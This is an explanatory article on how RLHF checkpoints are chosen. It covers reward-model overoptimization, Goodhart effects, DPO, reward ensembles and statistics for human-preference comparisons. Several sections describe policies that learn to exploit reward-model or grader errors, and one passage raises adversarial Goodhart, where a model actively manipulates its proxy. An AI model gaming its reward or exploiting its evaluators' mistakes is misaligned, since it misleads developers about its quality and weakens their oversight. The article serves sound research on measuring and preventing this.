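# Choosing checkpoints in reinforcement learning from human feedback: criteria beyond the reward model's score

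## Checkpoints and how one is chosen

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. Developers use it when people can recognize quality but can't write it down as a formula, as with a good summary. Training takes many steps, and at intervals the software saves a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior. Each saved copy is called a checkpoint. Developers normally put only one checkpoint from a run into use, and the choice matters because different checkpoints can answer the same prompt quite differently.

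### How RLHF works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of the procedure that became standard. The OpenAI team used three steps to turn GPT-3, which could only continue a text, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions.

The team began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Contractors wrote example answers, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them, on about 13,000 prompts in all.

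Next came the reward model. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. From these pairs a second model learned to give any response a score that predicts what people prefer. Training minimizes this loss:

loss = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, y_w the response the labeler preferred, y_l the one the labeler rejected, r the score, and E an average over all comparisons. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability. The predicted share of labelers who prefer the higher-scoring response is about 73 percent when the scores differ by 1 and about 88 percent when they differ by 2, while equal scores correspond to an even split. The loss depends only on these differences, so adding 5 to every score would leave it unchanged.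 The team fixed the zero point by convention, setting the average score of the contractors' own answers to 0. Comparing a score of 2.4 from one reward model with a score of 2.1 from another therefore does not show which response is better.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model is now the policy, meaning a rule that turns prompts into responses. It writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring responses more likely. Ouyang's team took this step from Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, who had trained models to summarize Reddit posts. The full reward contains a penalty:

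R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ]

The fraction compares how likely the response is under the trained policy π with how likely it is under the SFT model. If the policy is ten times as likely as the SFT model to produce a response and β is 0.1, that response loses 0.23 points of reward. The average of the fraction's logarithm over the policy's responses is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL distance, which measures how far training has moved the policy from the SFT model. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer. It also keeps responses close to those used to train the reward model, where the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

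The reward model's score is called a proxy reward because training maximizes it in place of what people want. Past some point, the proxy reward may keep rising while true quality falls. This stage is known as overoptimization, and Stiennon's team saw it in their models' summaries. To find that point, experimenters need a trusted score to treat as the truth, which they call the gold reward.

### Where the candidates come from

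The obvious candidates are checkpoints from successive steps of one run. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models to understand implied meaning, such as indirect requests and metaphors, and saved a checkpoint at every step. Each step used 128 prompts, and training made four passes over at most 3,000 prompts, so each run produced fewer than a hundred candidates.

Other candidates come from separate runs. A team can get a different policy from the same recipe by changing the seed, the number that starts the random number generator; Park and colleagues trained one of their models three times. A team can also change a setting, as Stiennon's team did when it trained policies at several values of β, which ended at different KL distances from the same starting point.

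Candidates also come from successive rounds of training. Ouyang's procedure allows the second and third steps to repeat. Labelers compare responses from the current best policy, a new reward model learns from those comparisons, and a new policy trains against it. Choosing the current best policy is already a form of checkpoint selection, and it determines which responses labelers judge next, though in practice most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models. Scores from different rounds come from different reward models, so they aren't directly comparable, for the reason given above.

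### Reward, selection, test and release

People in the field use "evaluation" for several different things. The training reward is the number the algorithm maximizes, computed on training prompts. A selection metric is any measure, single or combined, that someone uses to rank or exclude checkpoints. It may be the training reward itself or a separate measure such as a win rate, which is the share of side-by-side comparisons in which a checkpoint's response beats a fixed opponent's. The final test comes after the choice and is used to show outsiders how good the chosen model is. The release decision is about whether anyone should use the model at all.

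Training data and final evaluations can reflect different priorities. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness to the user first when they collected training data, but in the final evaluations they told labelers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the team cared most about those. Anyone choosing between checkpoints before the final evaluations would have had to decide which standard the selection metric should follow.

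Selection also differs from release because a ranking always has a top checkpoint, even when none is good enough to release. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Credit Where It Matters*, trained agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer terminal. One of their comparison runs used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several attempts at a task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They took the run's best checkpoint on held-out tasks and used Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate benchmark, for the final test. The selection rule had worked as designed, but the chosen checkpoint solved only 11.1 percent of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 15.3 percent for the supervised model from which the run had started.

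A threshold rule can avoid that outcome because it excludes any checkpoint that fails a set limit on some measure, whatever its other scores. However, it may exclude every checkpoint. When checkpoints rank differently on several measures, analysts often look at the Pareto front. A checkpoint is on the front if no other checkpoint scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one.

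### Why the prompts must be separate

A policy may do well on a prompt because it has trained on that prompt. Choosing a checkpoint therefore requires prompts the policy has never trained on. These prompts form the selection set, which is used only to choose between checkpoints. The test requires a third group of prompts, separate from both the training prompts and the selection set.

A random split of customer prompts would put near-copies in both the training and evaluation data, because customers tend to send many variations of one request. Ouyang's team split their prompts by user, so that no user's prompts appeared in both the training data and the validation or test data, and capped each user at 200 prompts. Stiennon's team held out about 5 percent of 123,169 Reddit posts. Tian, Tang and Wu (2026), in *Learning after Execution with Action-Specific Credit*, split by date instead. They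 trained a model to write drawing programs that reproduce a picture, and gathered 1,095 evaluation examples from material available only from 2026 onward. They used 150 of these to choose the checkpoint and for other analysis during the project, and left the other 945 untouched until the end.

The winning checkpoint's score on the selection set will, on average, overestimate its quality. Every measured score reflects both quality and luck, and the top scorer among many checkpoints is likely to have had better luck than most. Scoring it again on a fresh set of prompts removes this bias.

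### Choosing the start

Before reinforcement learning begins, developers choose a checkpoint from the series produced by supervised fine-tuning. It becomes both the policy's starting point and the reference for the KL penalty. Because KL distance is measured from this checkpoint, two policies at equal distances from different starting checkpoints can be very different models.

People usually choose the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, which is the one that assigns the highest probability to held-out human answers. Ouyang's team instead trained for 16 passes through the data and chose the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model by its reward-model score on validation prompts. Their validation loss began to worsen after one pass, but further passes improved both the reward model's scores and people's ratings.

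Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Select Before Use* that the lowest-loss rule often fails. Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning rewards imitation, while training on preferences needs a model that can tell a better response from a worse one. Stiennon's paper helps to explain the gap by pointing out that the imitation objective does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice among synonyms. Li, Wu and colleagues instead propose RewardRank, which estimates, without any further training, how well a candidate already agrees with the preferences it is about to learn. In the best case, starting from the model RewardRank picked raised the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the advantage of longer answers, by 67.6 percent relative to the baselines. A relative gain of that size would lift a win rate of 10 percent to just under 17 percent. The figure comes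 from the Zephyr recipe, which trains on preference pairs directly, with no separate reward model, so the size of the gain may not carry over to RLHF proper, though its direction agrees with what Ouyang's team saw.

### The usual rules for the final choice

The simplest rule is to keep the last checkpoint. This takes no extra work and leaves no room for favoritism, but the budget mostly determines when a run ends. Tian and colleagues trained a model for 125 iterations, after which its programs produced a valid picture 81.9 percent of the time. Another 100 iterations of the same training raised that to 88.3 percent, so the first endpoint had come too early. In Li and colleagues' GRPO run on terminal tasks, the endpoint came too late. The reward rose and then lost much of the gain, and the training signal was exactly zero in 43 of the last 45 updates. For their own method, Tian and colleagues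 used the 150 development examples to choose checkpoint 100 of a 125-iteration run.

Picking the step with the highest training reward takes almost as little work, since the rewards are already logged. But these rewards are noisy. Each update in the terminal experiments used only four tasks, with eight attempts at each, so a peak may occur mainly because that step's four tasks were easy.

Many careful teams choose the checkpoint with the highest held-out reward. In 2022, Ouyang's team did this for two comparison models they had fine-tuned on public datasets, using reward-model scores on validation prompts. In the terminal experiments, the chosen checkpoint was the one with the highest success rate on a selection set of 54 to 65 tasks, depending on the model and the data source. The same rule applied to every rival method, which made the comparison fairer because a method that collapsed late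 in training was still judged on its best earlier checkpoint.

Some teams choose the checkpoint with the best score on a public benchmark. This makes the results easy to compare with published ones, but the benchmark can then no longer serve as an independent test of the chosen checkpoint. Both Li's team and Park's kept their benchmarks out of the selection for that reason. A benchmark's tasks can also differ from what users ask for. Ouyang's team found that about 57 percent of their customers' requests were for open-ended writing and brainstorming, while about 18 percent were for classification and question answering, which are common in public datasets because machines can grade them.

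Held-out reward is the best of these defaults for guarding against memorization, because it tests whether the policy's success extends to new prompts. But it can't show whether the reward is worth maximizing. If a policy has learned to write long summaries because its reward model overrates them, it will write long summaries for the held-out posts too and receive the same inflated scores.

How much this matters depends on where the reward comes from. In the terminal experiments, a program checked the finished work and returned pass or fail, so the score was comparatively close to the intended goal. RLHF has no such program. The *PRAGREST* experiments are closer to RLHF, although their judgments came from a model rather than people. Park's team generated a new selection set with 100 questions in each of six categories, removed any that matched a training question, and scored every checkpoint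 on the same questions. The grader was the original, untrained version of the model, which compared each answer with a reference answer. The same grader had supplied the correctness part of the training reward, and *PRAGREST* states that selection accuracy is the training reward "computed on held-out data, rather than a separate evaluation metric."

The team also checked the grader against two human annotators on 100 examples. At the strictness the team adopted, the annotators agreed with 78 percent of the answers the grader accepted. They had marked the rest wrong or declined to label them, so some of these may be ambiguous rather than wrong. Still, a checkpoint that became better at producing answers the grader wrongly accepts would have scored higher in both training and selection, and nothing in the protocol would have caught it.

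When two checkpoints tied, Park's team chose the later one. They called this the more conservative choice because the later checkpoint had absorbed more of the training signal. That is reasonable if the signal is accurate, but if the model is mostly learning the grader's mistakes late in training, the earlier checkpoint is safer.

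## Why the checkpoint with the highest reward can be the wrong one

The case against choosing a checkpoint by its reward runs as follows:

1. The reward model predicts people's preferences imperfectly.
2. Training moves the policy toward responses unlike those the reward model learned from.
3. Among these unfamiliar responses, training favors the ones the reward model overrates.
4. Past some point, therefore, the proxy reward keeps rising while quality falls, and the checkpoint with the highest reward lies beyond that point.

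Quality does not necessarily fall when the policy learns to write responses that the reward model overrates. An overrated response may still be better than anything the policy wrote before, in which case the reward model's errors slow the improvement without reversing it. Only experiments can show whether quality falls, and how soon.

### Evidence for the premises

Reward models make mistakes, but they can do quite well on familiar material. Stiennon and colleagues trained a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters that agreed with labelers' choices between summaries of news articles 66.5 percent of the time, about as often as labelers agreed with each other (66.9 percent). It also detected changes in meaning, scoring original Reddit summaries above copies that reversed the roles of the people in them 97.2 percent of the time. If the policy kept writing summaries like these, its reward would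 be a decent basis for choosing a checkpoint.

But the policy changes during training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that its KL distance from the initial policy grew throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when they applied no KL penalty. This growth doesn't prove that the reward model can no longer score the policy's outputs reliably, because KL distance also counts changes unrelated to the reward.

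*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence. The team trained five reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed. Such models should disagree most about responses whose correct score the comparisons don't determine. When the team trained a policy to maximize the average of the five scores, the variance between the scores almost tripled. When they subtracted a multiple of that variance from the reward, the variance grew only a little, so the large increase wasn't an unavoidable effect of training. Maximizing the plain average most likely led the policy toward responses that some of the five models overrated.

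### What labelers saw

Stiennon's team tested the conclusion with human judges. They trained summarization policies with different KL penalties against an early version of their reward model, then asked labelers to compare the results with summaries written by the Reddit posters. Light training improved the summaries. When the policies were trained further, labelers liked their summaries less than the reward model predicted. Eventually the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences, so picking the policy with the highest reward would have been worse than picking one at random.

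These policies came from separate runs, so the experiment doesn't trace successive checkpoints of a single run. That may not matter much, because in the later experiments by Gao and colleagues, true quality depended only on the KL distance a policy had reached, whatever penalty they had used.

Ranking checkpoints with an automatic metric that was not used in training does not necessarily solve the problem. Stiennon's team tested ROUGE, a common metric that measures how much wording a summary shares with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57 percent of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50 percent of the time, the level of chance, on pairs from the model trained with human feedback. The log probability that the supervised model assigned to a summary did no better. The reward models still agreed with labelers 62 percent of the time.

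Nobody had trained these policies to score well on ROUGE, so exploitation can't explain the drop. More likely, the summaries had become good enough that word overlap with the reference summaries no longer distinguished better ones from worse ones. A metric that worked on early checkpoints may therefore be useless on late ones, even if training never used it. The reward model was the best automatic measure on the team's main policies and became misleading only when they pushed optimization much further.

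### A formula for the rise and fall

Stiennon's experiment shows the curve at only a few points, because human judgments are expensive. Gao's team avoided that cost by replacing the human judges with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold reward as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90 percent of those labels. They then trained policies against the proxies and used the gold reward model to measure the quality of the responses.

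For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold reward:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL distance, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. (This β is unrelated to the coefficient of the KL penalty.) Gold reward is measured in standard deviations of the gold scores, with the starting policy at 0. The α term represents the early gains, while β controls how strongly further training reduces them. The team acknowledge that the formula probably fails at the very start of training, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. The other forms they tried fitted worse.

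The peak follows from setting the slope to zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Substituting d* into the formula gives a peak gold reward of βd*. With the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.4, d* is exp(1.5), or about 4.48, which corresponds to a KL distance of about 20.

| KL distance | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 |
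| 100 | 10.00 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.18 | 0.00 |

The proxy reward keeps climbing, roughly in proportion to d, so its curve doesn't show where the peak is. If the run ended at a KL distance of 100, choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward would select the last one and lose more than half of the available gain. By a KL distance of about 148, the policy would be no better than when it started.

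The peak is at least broad. Stopping at half the best KL distance loses about 5 percent of the gain, and stopping at twice the best distance loses about 7 percent. A rough outside measure of quality could therefore be nearly as useful as a perfect one for choosing a checkpoint.

The peak's location is much harder to predict. If β were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from a KL distance of 20 to about 106. Gao's team found that larger reward models had smaller values of β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. More training data also helped, though less predictably, and below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The policy's size mattered surprisingly little. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from training than one with 1.2 billion, but both peaked at almost the same KL distance.

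A KL distance that is safe for one method doesn't carry over to another. The study also tested best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, without changing the model's weights. Even when n is 60,000, the KL distance is only about 10, and reinforcement learning needs a much larger distance to achieve the same improvement.

Adding a KL penalty made the gold reward level off at a shorter KL distance, much as stopping the run early would, but didn't change the curve of gold reward against distance. The team warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings. At any given KL distance, runs with a penalty reached a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward. This can mislead anyone comparing checkpoints from several runs, because a checkpoint from a run with a heavier penalty can score higher without being any better.

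No human judged the results of this study, but other work supports the rise and fall it found. Coste and colleagues reproduced the pattern with openly available models, and Stiennon's labelers had already seen it. The precise formula, however, rests on synthetic judgments alone. Synthetic judgments also leave out a separate problem, which is that labels can depart from what people want, as when labelers approve of an answer that only looks right.

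### Why ordinary noise would not spoil the choice

The usual explanation for why the checkpoint with the highest reward can be the wrong one is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." But the law covers several different failures, and one of them gives no reason to distrust a ranking of checkpoints by reward.

Suppose the proxy reward equals the gold reward plus independent random noise. The response with the top score will then tend to have had lucky noise, so it will be worse than its score suggests. This is regressional Goodhart, one of four kinds in a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant that Gao and colleagues apply to their results. If the gold reward X and the noise Z both follow normal distributions, the expected gold reward of a response with proxy reward p is

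E[X] + (p − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

With means of 0 and equal variances, the fraction is one half, so a proxy reward of 2 predicts a gold reward of 1, and a proxy reward of 3 predicts 1.5. The scores are inflated, but a higher score always predicts higher quality. The checkpoint with the highest reward would therefore be less good than expected but still the best available choice.

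The case against choosing the checkpoint with the highest reward requires quality to fall as the score rises, and this kind of noise in the reward model can't produce that. Gao's team did observe a fall, so something else must have caused it, possibly a different kind of noise. If very large errors are common enough, the highest scores consist mostly of error, and expected quality falls back toward the average.

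The team think the main cause was extremal Goodhart, in which a pattern that holds in the reward model's training data stops holding outside it. For example, longer answers may be better only up to a point, while the reward model has learned that longer is always better. They attribute most of the β term to this effect. If β were 0, the formula would reduce to R = αd, quality would keep rising throughout training, and the checkpoint with the highest reward would be the best one.

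Causal Goodhart arises when a feature correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. If well-informed writers tend to quote figures, a reward model may learn to score figures highly, and a policy can then add figures without being any better informed. In these experiments, the effect would look much like noise, and part of the expected gain would not appear. Adversarial Goodhart arises when the policy actively manipulates the proxy. The team thought the models they studied in 2022 were not capable of this, and warned that their formulas might break down for models that were.

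### Picking a better reward model

One way to reduce this problem is to use a reward model with fewer errors. Larger reward models help, as the falling β shows, but developers often judge reward models by their accuracy on held-out comparisons, which is an unreliable measure of their quality.

Coste's team optimized against each of five small reward models separately, using best-of-n sampling. The model with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize, but others with lower losses did. Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss are equally robust to optimization. The two results are compatible because Gao's reward models differed greatly in size and data, whereas Coste's differed only in their seeds and had almost the same loss. Validation loss may therefore distinguish a good reward model from a poor one without helping to choose between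 two similar ones.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) reports a failure that is harder to attribute to small differences. Its reward models are language models that act as judges, reading two stories and writing which one is better. "Answer-only" judges gave just the verdict, while "thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning first. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes for stories, supplied the gold standard. Policies learned by online direct preference optimization, in which the policy writes two stories, the judge picks one, and an update makes the chosen story more likely relative to the other.

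On a fixed set of stories, the thinking judges agreed with the gold verdicts more often than the answer-only judges at every size, but the policies trained with them were usually worse. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the answer-only judge had the higher peak gold rating. The average gap was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means the higher-rated policy would win about two in three comparisons.

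The choice of judge checkpoint also mattered. The team trained policies with successive checkpoints of one thinking judge, which matched 79.2 percent of the gold verdicts after 250 training steps and 82.3 percent after 300. The 250-step judge trained the better policy, so selecting the judge by validation accuracy would have picked the wrong checkpoint.

The policies also declined after their peaks, by an average of 130 Elo points with thinking judges and 60 with answer-only ones. In one run with a trained thinking judge, the policy peaked at 803 but fell to 501 by step 460, while the policy with the off-the-shelf version of the same judge was at 542 at that step. Training the judge had led to a better policy at its peak, but someone who compared only the final checkpoints would have concluded that it did harm.

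The evidence for the difference between the two kinds of judge is weaker than the evidence for the decline. The gold judge was itself an answer-only model from the same family, so it may favor policies trained with similar judges. When the team had a different, larger model compare the best outputs, the answer-only side won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to even to show that either side was better. The two kinds of judge also learned by different methods, so the result doesn't show that reasoning caused the damage.

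### Training without a reward model

Direct alignment methods, of which direct preference optimization (DPO) is the best known, train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that overoptimization still occurs with these methods. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven strengths of the constraint that keeps the policy close to its starting point. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with human-written ones.

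Win rates rose and then fell as KL distance grew. Gao's formula fit the curve well with win rate in place of gold reward, though a quadratic in d fit about equally well. Under looser constraints, most runs peaked a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data. In those runs, a developer who saved only the model at the end of the pass would have missed the best checkpoint.

Training metrics were little help in finding the best checkpoint. These methods define an implicit reward, based on how much more likely a response has become since the start of training, and its accuracy is how often it ranks the preferred response higher. For DPO and one of the other methods, neither this accuracy nor the training loss was closely related to win rate. The third method showed a weak relation, but only because larger models had both better training metrics and higher win rates.

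Rafailov's team explain this by showing that very different policies can minimize the same loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives A and B equal probability. The data contain two comparisons between A and B, with one win for each, and C never appears. The loss then depends only on the ratio of A's probability to B's. A policy that gives A and B 50 percent each minimizes it, but so does a policy that gives them 1 percent each and gives C, which nobody has judged, the other 98 percent.

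### How far the data can carry the policy

If overoptimization comes from what the comparisons leave open, more comparisons should allow more training. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, worked out how much more. They treat the quality of each possible response as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest, so the most a policy can do is find the best of those 2M. On average, the best of 2M draws exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log 2M). Distance sets a separate limit, since a policy within KL distance K of its start can gain at most σ√(2K). Whichever limit is lower applies. (The full result also allows for only some responses being relevant to a given prompt.)

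The useful KL distance therefore grows with the logarithm of M, and doubling the comparisons adds only about 0.7 to it. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on quality by less than 40 percent.

Aouad and colleagues tested this over the same range, with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and best-of-n sampling. For the smallest proxy, the peak gain followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit. The R² was 0.990 for log M and 0.803 for √M, so the growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. They didn't train policies or use human labels. The 0.7 figure also doesn't transfer to a PPO run, because reinforcement learning uses up KL distance much faster than best-of-n does.

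Their theory explains why gains stop, but not why quality falls. The ideal proxy in their proof scores each response at its expected quality given the comparisons, and optimizing against it does no harm on average, no matter how far the optimization goes. The fall must come from real reward models, which can give high scores that the comparisons don't support.

### When reward is a sound basis for the choice

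Before quality peaks, it rises with the reward, so someone too suspicious of high rewards would choose a checkpoint that is too early. Raychev and colleagues trained one set of policies with an answer-only judge at five strengths of constraint. The loosest constraint gave the best results under the gold standard, with a peak rating of 1122 compared with 357 under the tightest. Because the reward rises both before and after the peak, evaluators need another measure to tell whether a run has passed it.

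The reward score is also more trustworthy for models that weren't trained to increase it. This is why Ouyang and colleagues could reasonably choose their supervised InstructGPT model by reward score instead of validation loss. Supervised training had only taught the model to imitate human answers, so nothing had pushed it toward the reward model's errors. Choosing the highest scorer from a few candidates favors those errors slightly, but far less than PPO's thousands of updates do, so the same score is weaker evidence of quality for a PPO checkpoint.

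More conservative scoring also helps. Coste's team tried two rules for combining the scores of five reward models: taking the lowest score, and taking the average minus a multiple of the variance. With a small KL penalty of 0.01, either rule prevented overoptimization, and quality held up even when they extended training to 10,000 steps. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the policy clearly worse. One could score checkpoints by the same rules. However, the five reward models were trained on the same labels, and taking the lowest score can't reveal an error they all share.

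Developers can also update the reward model with comparisons of the current policy's responses. Gao's team calculated that splitting a total distance d into k equal rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold reward. In the invented example above, one update halfway to d = 10 would raise the gold reward from 0.79 to about 3.56. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, and the team didn't test it. Even if it holds, reward can only help to choose between checkpoints from the same round, because scores from different reward models aren't comparable.

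Even a reward that tracked preference perfectly would not measure abilities that the comparisons don't test. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's, but that InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. They greatly reduced these losses, without lowering labelers' preference scores, by mixing in updates on the kind of text GPT-3 was originally trained on. Labelers can therefore like two policies equally even though one has lost skills that the other kept.

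## Human preference as a test of checkpoints

The most direct way to find out whether a run has passed its peak is to show people two checkpoints' responses to the same prompt and record which response they prefer. If people favor the earlier checkpoint, further training has made the model worse by their standard. But a clear answer often takes more judgments than teams collect, and people sometimes prefer responses that are bad for them.

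### From comparisons to a ranking

The simplest summary of human preferences is the win rate against a fixed opponent, but even this depends on how evaluators treat ties. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin et al., 2023) compared Meta's largest Llama 2-Chat model with ChatGPT. Raters preferred Llama's answer in 36 percent of comparisons and called 31.5 percent ties, which leaves 32.5 percent for ChatGPT. Llama's win rate is 36 percent if ties count as losses, about 52 percent if they count as half a win, and about 53 percent if they are excluded.

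A win rate also depends on the opponent. Averaging win rates treats all wins equally, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, so a model that faced weak opponents looks better than it is. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each checkpoint a score θ:

P(i beats j) = σ(θ_i − θ_j)

The reward model's loss uses the same function σ, but with scores for single responses instead of whole models. Software finds the scores that make the observed wins and losses most probable. As with reward scores, only differences matter, so evaluators fix one checkpoint's score, for example by setting the starting checkpoint's score to 0.

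Elo scores express the same thing on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_i − E_j)/400))

One unit of θ is worth about 174 Elo points.

Suppose people prefer checkpoint B to A in 60 percent of comparisons, and C to B in 60 percent. Each preference corresponds to a gap of about 70 Elo points, so C should beat A about 69 percent of the time, even if nobody has compared them. If evaluators then compare C and A as often as the other pairs, and C wins only 60 percent, no set of scores fits all three results. The best fit puts B about 47 points above A and C about 47 points above B, which implies win rates of 57 percent for B over A and for C over B, and 63 percent for C over A. The ranking is still right, but every predicted win rate is slightly off. If people instead preferred A to C in 60 percent of comparisons, all three checkpoints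 would get the same score, even though people had a preference within each pair.

### How many comparisons it takes

Neighboring checkpoints may differ only slightly, and small differences take many comparisons to detect. If δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50 percent, the number required is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² / 4δ²

Here z₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, which wrongly finds a difference between equal checkpoints one time in 20. For 80 percent power, z₂ is 0.84, and the test detects a real difference of size δ four times in five. Distinguishing a win rate of 52 percent from 50 percent therefore takes 7.85 / 0.0016, or about 4,900 comparisons.

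| True win rate | Elo lead | Comparisons at 80% power | Comparisons at 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 7 | 19,600 | 26,300 |
| 52% | 14 | 4,900 | 6,600 |
| 55% | 35 | 780 | 1,050 |
| 60% | 70 | 200 | 260 |

These numbers exclude ties. If raters called ties as often as they did between Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT, getting 4,900 decisive comparisons would require about 7,200 comparisons in total. The formula also assumes independent judgments, but 4,900 votes on the same 100 prompts contain much less information than votes on 4,900 different prompts.

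Testing each checkpoint against a fixed opponent, instead of against the other checkpoint, requires even more comparisons. Both win rates are then noisy, so telling 52 percent from 50 percent takes about 9,800 comparisons per checkpoint, four times the total needed when the two are compared directly. A fixed opponent is convenient for tracking a long run, but direct comparison is better for choosing between two finalists.

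Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, 17.6 percent had a win rate within 10 points of even. Two checkpoints from one run are likely to be closer than two different models. Lee also proved that when a difference is spread over all kinds of prompts, no way of dividing the judgments among prompts helps much. When the difference is concentrated in a few kinds of prompt, a small pilot study can find them. An inconclusive comparison therefore often means that the team collected too few judgments, and is weak evidence that two checkpoints are equally good.

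A large number of votes doesn't guarantee a stable winner either. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or three in 100,000, could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. They searched for the most influential votes, so removing votes at random would affect the ranking far less. Still, a lead that depends on so few votes is no reason to choose one checkpoint over another.

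### Testing a run with human judges

Stiennon's labelers compared policies from separate runs. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers compare successive checkpoints from the same run. Each worker talked to two checkpoints of Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter assistant at once. At each turn both checkpoints replied, the worker picked the better reply, and the conversation continued from there. The team threw out choices where the worker was unsure and fitted Elo scores to the rest.

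The team then had each checkpoint answer held-out prompts, scored the answers with the reward model, and converted the scores to predicted Elo points. Judged by the crowdworkers' choices, the models improved a great deal during training, but the team writes that the predictions "significantly overestimate" the measured Elo scores. They plot the gap without giving a figure for it.

To find the cause, the team computed Elo scores in four ways:

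| Conversations | Basis of the score |
|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Average reward |
| Crowdworkers' conversations | Average reward |
| Crowdworkers' conversations | The reward model's choice between each pair of replies |
| Crowdworkers' conversations | The crowdworkers' own choices |

Each row changes one thing from the row above. Replacing average rewards with the reward model's choices made little difference, so the conversion from scores to Elo points was not the main problem. Moving from held-out prompts to real conversations explained "a significant proportion" of the gap. In the crowdworkers' conversations, the checkpoints under test had written all the assistant's turns, whereas in the held-out prompts other models had written the earlier turns and the checkpoint added only the last reply.

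Much of the overestimate therefore came from the choice of prompts. A team could reduce it by scoring checkpoints on conversations people have had with them. The rest comes from disagreement between the reward model and people about the same pairs of replies, which a team can detect only by collecting human comparisons.

A reward model can overestimate how much checkpoints have improved and still rank them correctly. Suppose it predicts leads of 200 and 300 Elo points over the starting model for an early and a late checkpoint, and the real leads are 100 and 150. The late checkpoint is still better. The ranking is wrong only if the overestimate grows by more points than the predicted lead does, for example if the late checkpoint's real lead is 80.

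Elo scores from separate rounds of testing are also hard to compare. Bai's team found smaller gaps between their starting models than in an earlier study. They mainly attributed this to a change in how the models sampled words, but thought that the workers or their expectations might also have changed. The same people should therefore compare all the candidate checkpoints at the same time, with the same sampling settings.

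### How Meta chose between versions of Llama 2

Few teams can afford to collect human comparisons for every candidate checkpoint. Touvron and colleagues trained five successive versions of Llama 2-Chat with RLHF, trying several variants of each. They shortlisted variants using scores from their latest reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and used human evaluation only for major versions.

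The team added checks to catch variants that exploited the reward models' errors. Three annotators rated answers on a seven-point scale, and the reward models' scores matched the ratings well overall. The team also used another, more general reward model, trained on public preference data, and found no sign of divergence. They suspected this was because they had collected new comparisons of the latest model's responses before each round.

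Meta also had GPT-4 compare Llama's answers with ChatGPT's, presented in random order. Llama's win rate was lower with GPT-4 as the judge than with Meta's own reward models, but it was still above 60 percent for the latest version. Human raters later compared the largest model with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts and preferred it in about 53 percent of the comparisons that weren't ties. The two figures come from different prompts, so the gap between them doesn't measure GPT-4's bias.

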